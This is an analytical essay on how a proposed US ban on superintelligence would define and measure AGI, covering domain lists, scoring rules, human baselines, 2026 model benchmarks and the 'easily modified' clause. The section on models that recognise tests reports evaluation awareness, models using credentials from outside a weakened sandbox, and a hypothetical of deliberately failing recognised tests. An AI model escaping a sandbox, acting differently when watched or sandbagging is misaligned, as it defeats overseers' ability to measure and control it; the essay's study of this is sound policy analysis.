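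The appeal to psychology doesn't settle how many domains there are. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains back to a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) counts nine in the same theory.

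McGrew's list counts the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI paper counts them as two domains worth ten points each. If they were a single domain, and GPT-5's score in it were the average of its two current scores, zero and four, its total would rise from 57% to 61%. Its lowest score would also no longer be zero, even though the model's memory had not improved.

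*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper defines intelligence to fit human minds. It imagines an AI made of four parts, each stupid alone but together as clever as a person. Such an AI might fail a test written for single minds. The objection is weaker against a statute that compares systems with humans, because a list of human abilities is then a natural place to start. But such a list will omit abilities that no human has, such as reading a thousand documents at once, and some of these may matter for control.

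### Rival lists

Burnell and colleagues also use ten domains, but very different ones. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 57 points, 29 of them for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues don't treat any of these three as a separate faculty, and they put knowledge of the world under memory. They do list executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties. In *A Definition of AGI*, the older paper, planning and understanding other people's beliefs are worth three points together. A model that is strong in the first three areas but has weak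 executive functions would therefore do much better under *A Definition of AGI* than under the newer list.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with hypothetical systems, so it is hard to know how much better it works. They report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also prefer to publish a profile of ten results without an overall score. *A Definition of AGI* likewise recommends showing the profile along with the total, because the total alone could mislead. A profile is more informative than a single number, but it can show whether a company has broken the law only if the law includes a breadth rule.

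### Physical tasks

Six of McGrew's sixteen abilities are physical or sensory, including smell, touch and the control of movement, and *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves them out. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero in those six, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%. A system with full marks in all ten cognitive domains and zero in the other six would score 62.5%. By count, it would meet a threshold of "most" domains but not one of "virtually all".

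*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight in its generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a program without a body cannot score above 0.5.

Both September wordings refer to "human cognitive performance and capabilities". The word "cognitive" probably also applies to "capabilities", but a defense lawyer could argue that it doesn't, and that a system that cannot fix a pipe or carry a patient falls short of human capabilities in many domains. Saying "cognitive capabilities" would be safer, since a system that can hire workers or operate machines over a network can be dangerous even if it can't do physical work itself.

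### Lists of jobs

A drafter could count occupations instead of mental abilities. Government statisticians already keep lists of occupations, compiled for other purposes, so it would be hard to accuse them of choosing the domains to help or hurt AI companies. Weighting each occupation by its total pay would give a test close to the one in OpenAI's charter.

Pay is an unstable weight, though, because AI changes it. Suppose a system can do jobs that account for 60 of every 100 dollars of wages, which meets a threshold of "most". If competition from the system then cuts pay in those jobs by four-fifths, they account for only 12 dollars out of 52, or 23%, and the system falls below the threshold although it can still do the same jobs. A statute could prevent this by fixing the weights at their values in a given year.

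A more serious problem is that pay is a poor guide to danger. Hardly anyone earns a living by designing pathogens or attacking power grids, so a list of domains weighted by wages would give those abilities almost no weight. Measures of profit are worse because they don't require ability in more than one domain. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* rejects that approach because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

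### Who keeps the list

Aguilera Briones used six approaches to defining AGI to check the claim that current AI qualifies because it outperforms a well-educated adult "on many cognitive tasks". The claim held under definitions that measure task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests, levels of ability or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth approach doesn't allow yes-or-no verdicts. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results are only illustrative. But "many cognitive tasks" is close to the September summary's "broad range of domains or tasks", which suggests that the summary's definition is also among the easiest to satisfy.

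The same paper argues that it matters who writes a definition and who may revise it, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Burnell and colleagues did their work at Google DeepMind, which the bill would regulate. *A Definition of AGI* has authors with a stake on the other side, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. These connections don't make either list wrong, but an official list would need to be written and revised by a body that both sides could accept.

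The owner would also have to decide when to change it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, publishes an index that averages the results of ten benchmarks. According to *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three widely used tests that the best models had largely mastered, and the leading model then scored 51. Replacing easy tests is good practice for ranking models, but if a ban depended on a fixed score in such an index, each change to harder tests would lower every system's score and loosen the ban.

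### Whether the choice of list matters

The list of domains would hardly matter if a system's abilities all reached the human level together, because "a broad range", "most" and "virtually all" would pick out the same systems at about the same time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested a related idea by treating AI models like people taking an intelligence test. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models.

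One such factor explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, compared with typically 40–60% in tests of humans. AI models seem to have become more specialised since. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began introducing models that reason at length before answering. The later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

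Even the 90% is weaker evidence than it appears. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. High correlation also doesn't mean equal ability, since scores in two domains could be perfectly correlated across models while one is always far above the human level and the other far below it. And the five benchmarks are all written tests that don't cover lasting memory or vision, where GPT-5 did badly.

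Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks some of the gaps in the AI of early 2026 are in the models' basic skills, so better software around the models would not be enough to close them. For jagged systems, the breadth rule can easily determine whether the ban applies.

### Reliable performance and best performance

A system may reach the human level in a domain on one attempt and miss it on the next. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same task can give very different results, especially if the task has many steps.

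Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and a person 99%. A tester who treats each step as a separate task will find them almost equal. But in a job of 20 steps, with no chance to correct a mistake, the system succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20) and the person 82% (0.99^20). A list of short tasks will therefore make a system look more broadly capable than a list of whole jobs would.

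Test errors cause the most trouble under a minimum rule, which requires a system to pass in every domain. If a system is at the human level in all ten domains, but each test has a 5% chance of failing it by mistake, it will pass all ten only 60% of the time (0.95^10). A rule that required six passes out of ten would almost never miss such a system. A law therefore needs more accurate tests as its threshold approaches "virtually all" domains.

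A regulator could judge each domain by typical results or by the best result the system can produce. Typical results matter more to an employer, who has to deal with the system's mistakes. But a cyberattack may need to work only once, so a law about loss of control has good reason to use the best result. The bill's word "capabilities" also supports this choice, since it refers to what a system can do. Judged by their best results, systems will pass in more domains, so the same breadth rule will cover more of them.

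### One missing ability

In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. It could not learn something one day and recall it the next. A system with only this gap could still score 90%, but the paper concedes that such "amnesia" would severely limit it.

For this reason Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects the plain average. He replaces it with a family of averages that runs from the ordinary average down to the minimum:

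M_p = ((r_1^p + r_2^p + … + r_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, high scores compensate less for low ones. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. For the invented system with six scores of 110 and four of 30, these four results are 78, 65, 53 and 30.

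Fourati used an earlier set of scores for GPT-5, which had an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of zero. His preferred measure, the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, was 24. The exact figures are not very reliable. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, and GPT-5 got 16 only because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were one point out of 100, the geometric mean would be about 39.

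Penalising weakness makes sense for deciding whether a system counts as AGI, but in a ban it exempts lopsided systems, however strong they are in other domains. Fourati also simulates a GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from zero to 30. Its average rises by only three points, to 61, but its geometric mean jumps to about 55. If a ban used the geometric mean, a developer could keep a powerful system well below the threshold by withholding one ability, then add it at the end.

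The minimum rule, which requires a system to pass in every domain, is the easiest to exploit. *A Definition of AGI* gives one point out of 100 for rhythm, so a system with full marks on everything else would score 99% and fall short of AGI. If a ban used the same list and required full marks, that system would be legal.

A lack of lasting memory is more serious than a lack of rhythm. Taking over a country would presumably require weeks or months of planning, and a system that forgot everything between sessions would be bad at it. A model can process a great deal of text at once, but the paper argues that this will not be enough for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. If that is right, lacking lasting memory may make a system safer, and a rule that exempts such a system may be sensible.

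The argument depends on the gap being real, which *a bad definition of agi* disputes. The paper tested memory with outside tools switched off, on the grounds that search engines and similar aids are workarounds that hide a weakness. Yet it let GPT-5 write out its reasoning step by step, which the post argues is just as much of a workaround. A model that keeps notes in a file has some lasting memory, just as a forgetful person can manage with a diary. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Their approach suits a legal ban better, since both September wordings define a banned "system".

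*A Definition of AGI* suggests that lasting memory might one day be added as a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A system that lacked only this module would be one component away from the human level in every domain. The modification clause in the 3 September summary might already cover such a system. The 23 September wording would cover it if "most domains" means a simple count, but not if a regulator applied a minimum.

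Every version of the breadth rule would allow some dangerous systems. *A Definition of AGI* names several kinds that could arrive before AGI, including "pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can run complex attacks on power grids and banks. Such a system might reach the human level in only two or three domains out of ten. A breadth rule low enough to cover it would also ban many harmless programs, so only a provision about the dangerous ability itself, such as the disempowerment clause, could ban the system without banning those programs too.

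## Whether the AI systems of 2026 already meet the threshold

The word "exhibits" refers to what a system can do now, so anyone can apply it to AI already on sale. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from the three largest American laboratories, released within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, on 9 November, followed by three of Google's Gemini 4 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also sells the model behind Fable to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

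Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models, with a score of 65 on the company's index. But the ranking only compares models with one another, so the top model could still be worse than a person.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

The best-known claim that AI has reached the human level came from OpenAI's Greg Brockman at the 3 September launch of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. He suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a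 very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also calls Astra AGI. But he had already said in March that AGI had arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, prefers to call Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

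These remarks are weak evidence of what the models can do, since the speakers use the term loosely and two of them profit from excitement about AI. They could still matter in a trial, because American courts generally let prosecutors use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards", and the 3 September summary also uses the word "match".

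A company at risk of dissolution would presumably advertise more cautiously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That may well be true, but a developer would also want to have it on record if a ban were in force.

### Mathematics, science and programming

The strongest case that AI already exceeds people is in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, up from 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026). These figures come without a human score for comparison, but the problems cover so many branches of mathematics that probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them, though a large team of specialists might.

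The evidence from physics comes from the developer, Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the company's model solved two open problems about black holes. One was whether black holes form abruptly as very small model universes heat up. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), physicists had found a calculation from 2003 too laborious to finish, and Fable finished it largely on its own. This is impressive, but it is better evidence that the model can carry out a long calculation than that it has insight, since people already knew what to calculate.

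The models do worse when the work depends on scientific judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, and 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, which overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

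The trial tested people working with the model, so it can't show how well the model would do alone. But it suggests that the model falls short of the best biologists. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 supports this. It found, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon.

In cybersecurity, the models are probably better than most specialists. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This is stronger evidence than Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, because skilled people have searched V8 for flaws for years, while ExploitBench has no human score for comparison. Help Net Security reports that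 Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, but some of these may have been in its training data unless Anthropic excluded them.

Programming results also lack human scores. Fable 5.2 has the top score, 69.9%, on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming jobs, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In a separate experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked the model to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as subagents, and after eight days the system started up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen. Hardly any programmer could do this alone in eight days, though a company could. Anthropic also chose which experiment to publish.

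### Office tasks and whole jobs

Two tests of office work do include a human comparison. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, graders compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model older than Astra, won or tied 83.0% of these comparisons, according to DevStyler. In OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, compared with 72.4% for humans.

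Both results fit "match or exceed" better than "exceed". The 83.0% counts ties as successes, so if more than two-thirds of the comparisons were ties, the professionals could have won more often than the model. OSWorld-Verified has roughly 360 tasks, so the standard error of the model's score alone is about √(0.75 × 0.25 / 360), or 2.3 points. The model's 2.6-point lead could therefore be due to chance.

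OpenAI published no GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra, although the company defines AGI by economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls this an odd omission. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the earlier Astra on an internal successor to GDPval, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain does not show how either model compares with people.

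AI systems score far lower on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI can complete from start to finish. In July 2026 the best system, Fable 5, completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5, the successor to the model that won or tied 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, completed 6.3%.

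The two tests cover different kinds of work, but part of the gap may come from the length of the projects, since errors add up over a long job. A client who orders an animation or a set of building plans needs all of it to be usable.

Scores on the index are also rising fast. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched. Opus 4.8, another recent Anthropic model, scored 8.3%, and Fable 5 scored roughly double that. Fable 5.2 is two versions newer than Fable 5 and would presumably do better, but it would need more than three times Fable 5's score to complete half the projects.

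Results on other tests of multi-step work are also middling. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, at 53.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. These scores show that AI is behind people only if typical employees would do better. They probably would on routine workflows in their own jobs, but they might not on a set of hard tasks from many professions.

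### Unfamiliar situations

A general system should also cope with situations that nobody has prepared it for. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's latest test, puts a system into game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments, so a model can match people on the basic score but cannot exceed them, however capable it is.

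GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with another. With the better software, it also used fewer moves than typical human testers on 96% of levels. Astra therefore exceeds people when performance is measured by moves, but roughly matches them when it is measured by environments solved.

The foundation does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Live Science also reports that outside researchers have complained that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. This is a fair objection to calling the model itself generally intelligent, but it matters less under a law that covers a whole "system", since prompts and supporting software are part of what a company sells.

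### A verdict on each wording

Under the 3 September summary, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". If "humans" means average adults, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly qualify, because they can solve research problems in mathematics, write large programs and find flaws in web browsers, which most adults can't do. The models' remaining weaknesses, such as poor lasting memory, don't disqualify them, because "a broad range" does not require every domain.

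It is less certain that current systems meet the threshold if they are compared with ordinary professionals in each field. The GDPval result suggests that even GPT-5.4 met it on individual tasks, since 44 occupations is surely a broad range. However, the Remote Labor Index suggests that no current system meets it on whole jobs. Because the summary's wording covers either domains or tasks, a prosecutor could use whichever is easier to prove, so the strongest current systems probably meet this wording too. Read literally, it would ban products that many people already use at work.

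The press release of 23 September requires a system to exceed humans "across most domains". If the baseline is the average adult, whether the models meet this threshold depends on which domains are listed. They would easily pass on a list of school and university subjects, but the ten psychological domains in *A Definition of AGI* are harder. Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but not sound, according to TecAdmin, so without extra software it would score zero for auditory processing. It would then need to pass in six of the other nine domains, including some of those for memory, vision and speed, where GPT-5 had large gaps.

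The scoring scale for that list also can't show that a system exceeds human ability, because full marks in a domain mean only that the system has the ability of a well-educated adult. A regulator would have to extend the scale before using it with the later wording.

The evidence does not show that any current system exceeds ordinary professionals in most domains. Mathematics and cybersecurity are good candidates for domains where one does, and programming may be another. For many other domains, developers only compare their new model with older or rival models. They publish p(S, d) but not h(d), the human level in the breadth rule, so nobody can calculate how far the system is above or below it.

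| Human baseline | "match or exceed", "broad range of domains or tasks" | "exceeds", "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Yes | Yes for a list of academic subjects; uncertain for a list of mental abilities |
| Ordinary professional in each field | Probably, counting tasks; no, counting whole jobs | Not shown |
| Best expert in each field | No | No |
| Large organisation | No | No |

The best-expert row is a "no" because the models plausibly reach that level in only a few fields, too few for either wording. Of the choices the drafters left open, the baseline makes the most difference. Superintelligence, as the summary defines it, is already on sale if "humans" means the public, but is still some way off if it means the best surgeon and the best lawyer.

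### From a test score to a legal fact

The table relies on published scores, which a court would have good reasons not to accept as they are. Some tests contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, updated the benchmark to address errors in 42% of its problems. If a company had already lost its charter because of the old version, restoring the company would be harder than correcting the benchmark and running it again.

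A test also can't measure much further improvement once models get nearly everything right. Astra has only 2.4 points left to gain on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a much better mathematician would score almost the same. Such a test could still show that a system had passed a 90% threshold, but not whether it "greatly" exceeds people, as Bostrom's definition requires.

Even when two models are compared on the same benchmark, their scores can cover different tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, using a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished work. According to International Business Times UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model had done some of the work. Including those nine tasks, 7% of the test, could have moved Fable's score by several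 points.

When Fable's safeguards block a dangerous request, Anthropic has an older and weaker model answer instead. Mythos, which has the same weights as Fable, would carry out many of these requests. Tests of Fable as sold to the public will therefore show less ability in cybersecurity and biology than the underlying model has. This raises a legal question, because "exhibits" could refer to the product or to the model inside it. The product is the more natural reading of "system", but that reading would let a developer lower a system's measured ability by adding a filter.

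Results also depend on the testers' effort, tools and budget. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models on the Remote Labor Index stronger scaffolds than the earlier ones, so the rise in scores is partly due to the software around the models. In the biology trial, teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which may have hidden some of the model's ability. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs about $27 and takes 44 minutes per task in the Artificial Analysis index, so a tester with a small budget would have to use a lower setting and would probably record a lower score.

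Whether a system meets a threshold can also depend on how many times the test is repeated. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard for it, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91^5 is about 0.625. If it always got some questions right and always failed the others, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5%.

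### Models that recognise tests

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for signs of this with tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

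The gap matters for interpreting Anthropic's other results. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), and most tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic's other evidence, including outside testing and reviews of transcripts from internal use, makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

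These audits concern behaviour, and they contain no evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides its abilities. But a capability threshold would be especially vulnerable to a model that did. If a model could do 88% of the tasks in a test, but recognised 43% of them as test tasks and deliberately failed those, it would score only about 50%. A ban would also give developers a reason not to look too closely for deliberate failures, because a low score would keep their product legal.

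### Failing to show an ability and lacking it

One success is usually enough to prove that a model has an ability, provided that the test is sound and the model had not seen the answer before, but no number of failures can rule the ability out. If a model fails all 30 of its attempts at a cyberattack, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who ran the model 50 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

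In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove that the system had the banned capabilities, so weak testing would help the defence. A licensing rule could instead make the developer prove that the system lacked them, but nobody can prove that completely for a general-purpose model. A regulator can fix the amount of testing effort in advance by specifying the settings, supporting software, budget and number of attempts. Two teams that followed the same procedure should then usually agree on whether a system exhibits a capability, though someone with more money or a better idea might still get the system to do more.

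## What it means that a model can easily be modified

A fixed testing procedure can show what a system does without modification. The summary of 3 September also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the same abilities. Fable 5.2, for example, doesn't accept sound, but a programmer could connect it to speech-recognition software in an afternoon. Giving it a lasting memory would take much more work. Whoever applies the clause has to decide which of these changes are easy.

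### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase goes back at least to the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which used it to define a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful across a wide range of contexts, and is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data). It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, gave GPT-4 as an example of a dual-use foundation model.

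The definition ends with a rule that a model still qualifies even if its provider adds technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the unsafe abilities. Under that rule, Fable and Mythos would be treated the same, although their safeguards differ. Sanders and Casar's summary has no such rule, but its modification clause might lead to the same result, since Anthropic could easily switch off its own filters.

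The order's vague definition did little harm, because the government used it for testing guidelines and reporting duties, not for a ban. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The term "covered frontier model" in his own 2026 order has a similar problem. Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, argues that AI systems have no fixed ceiling on their capabilities, because their behaviour changes with fine-tuning, supporting software and the setting they are used in. A model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a powerful cyber tool inside an automated pipeline. This is a good reason to include a modification clause, but if there is no ceiling, a clause that doesn't limit the modification could cover almost any model.

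In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applied the phrase to superintelligence in S. 2938, their U.S. Senate bill on AI testing. Their definition covers a system that has three characteristics or can easily be modified to have "all of the characteristics".

| | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 | Summary of 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | "could be easily modified to exhibit" | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | "can easily be modified to exhibit" |
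| Starting point | a model with at least tens of billions of parameters | artificial intelligence of any size | an AI system of any size |
| What the modified system must do | perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk | work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, and potentially change itself to escape control | match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks |
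| What depends on the definition | testing guidelines and reports | advice to Congress | a permanent ban |

Sanders and Casar very probably took their wording from S. 2938. Both texts use the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and apply it to "domains or tasks". The summary drops the requirements about autonomy and self-modification and replaces "most" with "a broad range", so a system can meet its definition much more easily. It also attaches criminal penalties to this broader definition. In S. 2938, the term "superintelligence" appears only in the list of what the testing program is to study. The bill's fines of at least $1 million a day apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not those systems are close to superintelligence.

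The word "all" in S. 2938 makes its modification clause harder to satisfy, because a single modified system must have all three characteristics at once. Suppose $30,000 of fine-tuning would make a model autonomous and another $30,000 would teach it to alter itself. If "easy" means $50,000 or less, each change is easy, but making both is not, because together they cost $60,000. Training a model on a new skill can also weaken an old one, so two changes that work separately may fail when combined.

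### What the clause is for

Suppose a company spends $200 million on a model that falls just below the human level, and another $50,000 of fine-tuning would raise it above that level. (These figures and the other costs below are invented.) Without a modification clause, the company could lawfully sell the model and leave the fine-tuning to its customers.

A ban without the "easily modified" clause would still apply to a customer who modified a model to exceed the thresholds, but there may be a great many customers. If 10,000 people hold the weights and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making that modification, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. The clause lets the government act against one company before it releases the model, which is far easier than watching 10,000 people afterward.

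Another provision in the summary might cover some of the same cases. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, which seems to describe a company that deliberately stopped short and sold instructions for the last step. But a prosecutor would need evidence of the company's purpose. A company that stopped because it ran out of money would have no such purpose, even though its model would be just as close to the threshold. The modification clause covers both companies because it depends on the model, not on why the developer stopped. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, keeps the wording about circumvention. If the introduced bill lacks a modification clause, the government would have to rely on that wording against a developer who stops short.

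The clause is useful even though a developer can stop just outside its limit, because fewer people can pay for the last step over the capability threshold when it costs more. If "easy" means up to $50,000, a developer can stop where that step costs $60,000, which thousands of small businesses could spend on fine-tuning. Only large companies and governments could spend $60 million. A drafter should therefore set the limit according to who must not be able to take the last step alone.

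### An exact statement

Let c(S, a, t) be the least that a person or company a would have to spend at date t to turn system S into one that meets the capability threshold. Let B be the modification budget, the most that a change may cost and still count as easy. The ban then covers S if

c(S, a, t) ≤ B.

If a system already meets the threshold, c is zero and the ban covers it whatever the budget. The word "exhibits" therefore describes the special case that needs no modification. The summary does not specify a, t or B.

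A budget in dollars is also too simple. A change might need only $5,000 of computing but depend on medical records that three hospitals hold, or on a skill that only fifty engineers in the world have. Most people couldn't make that change for any reasonable sum. So B should be a list of limits on money, time, computing, data and skill, and a change should count as easy only if it stays within all of them.

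It also matters whether the budget includes the cost of discovering how to make the change. Suppose a team tries 100 ways to fine-tune a model, at $50,000 each, and only the last one works. The discovery costs $5 million, but once the team publishes its method, anyone can repeat it for $50,000. If the budget includes the search, the change was hard for the team but became easy for everyone else when the method was published. Excluding the search would mean the change was easy even before anyone knew how to make it, which would make a developer responsible for methods that nobody has found. A criminal law should therefore include the cost of the search.

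### Easy for whom

The cost of modifying a model depends on who does it. Suppose a company that keeps a model on its own servers could bring it to the threshold for $50,000. An outsider with a copy of the weights would need $400,000, because the outsider lacks the company's tools and training data. A customer who can only send requests to the model could not do it at any price. If the ban's definition sets a budget of $100,000, it covers the model when the person making the change is the developer, but not when it is the outsider or the customer.

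Judging ease of modification by the developer's own costs would cover the most systems, but the same model might then be illegal at a leading laboratory and legal at a university. Laboratories would also have to stop further below the threshold as their engineers improved. Using the customer's costs avoids these problems and better reflects the danger of the public modifying a model. But it would let a company keep a model that its own engineers could make superintelligent in an afternoon, as long as no customer could make the same modification.

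The summary forbids both developing and deploying superintelligence, and a drafter could use a different *a* for each. For development, the relevant costs are the developer's, since nobody else has the model yet. For deployment, they are the costs of whoever receives the model or access to it.

The person who modifies a model may be responsible too. S. 2938's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system. "Substantially" could refer to the effort or to the effect. Fine-tuning for $50,000 is a small effort compared with the original $200 million training, but its effect is very substantial if it takes a model over the threshold. A law with a modification clause ought to go by the effect, since the clause is meant to cover small efforts that have large effects.

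### Easy at what date

A modification that is hard today may be easy in a few years. Suppose a company releases a model's weights when modifying the model to exceed the capability threshold would cost $20 million, and that this cost falls by a factor of four each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI workload. The modification would cost about $78,000 after four years and $20,000 after five. If the law counts a modification as easy when it costs $50,000 or less, the model would become illegal about four years and four months after its release, even if nobody had altered it.

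The law could test whether a model can easily be modified only once, on the day of release. The developer would then know whether the model was legal, but a model that was legal at release would stay legal even when thousands of people could afford to modify it to exceed the thresholds. Alternatively, the test could apply continuously. Everyone with a copy would then start breaking the law on the day the model became easy enough to modify, probably without knowing it. A website that hosted the file would be at risk too, because the bill as introduced also covers distribution.

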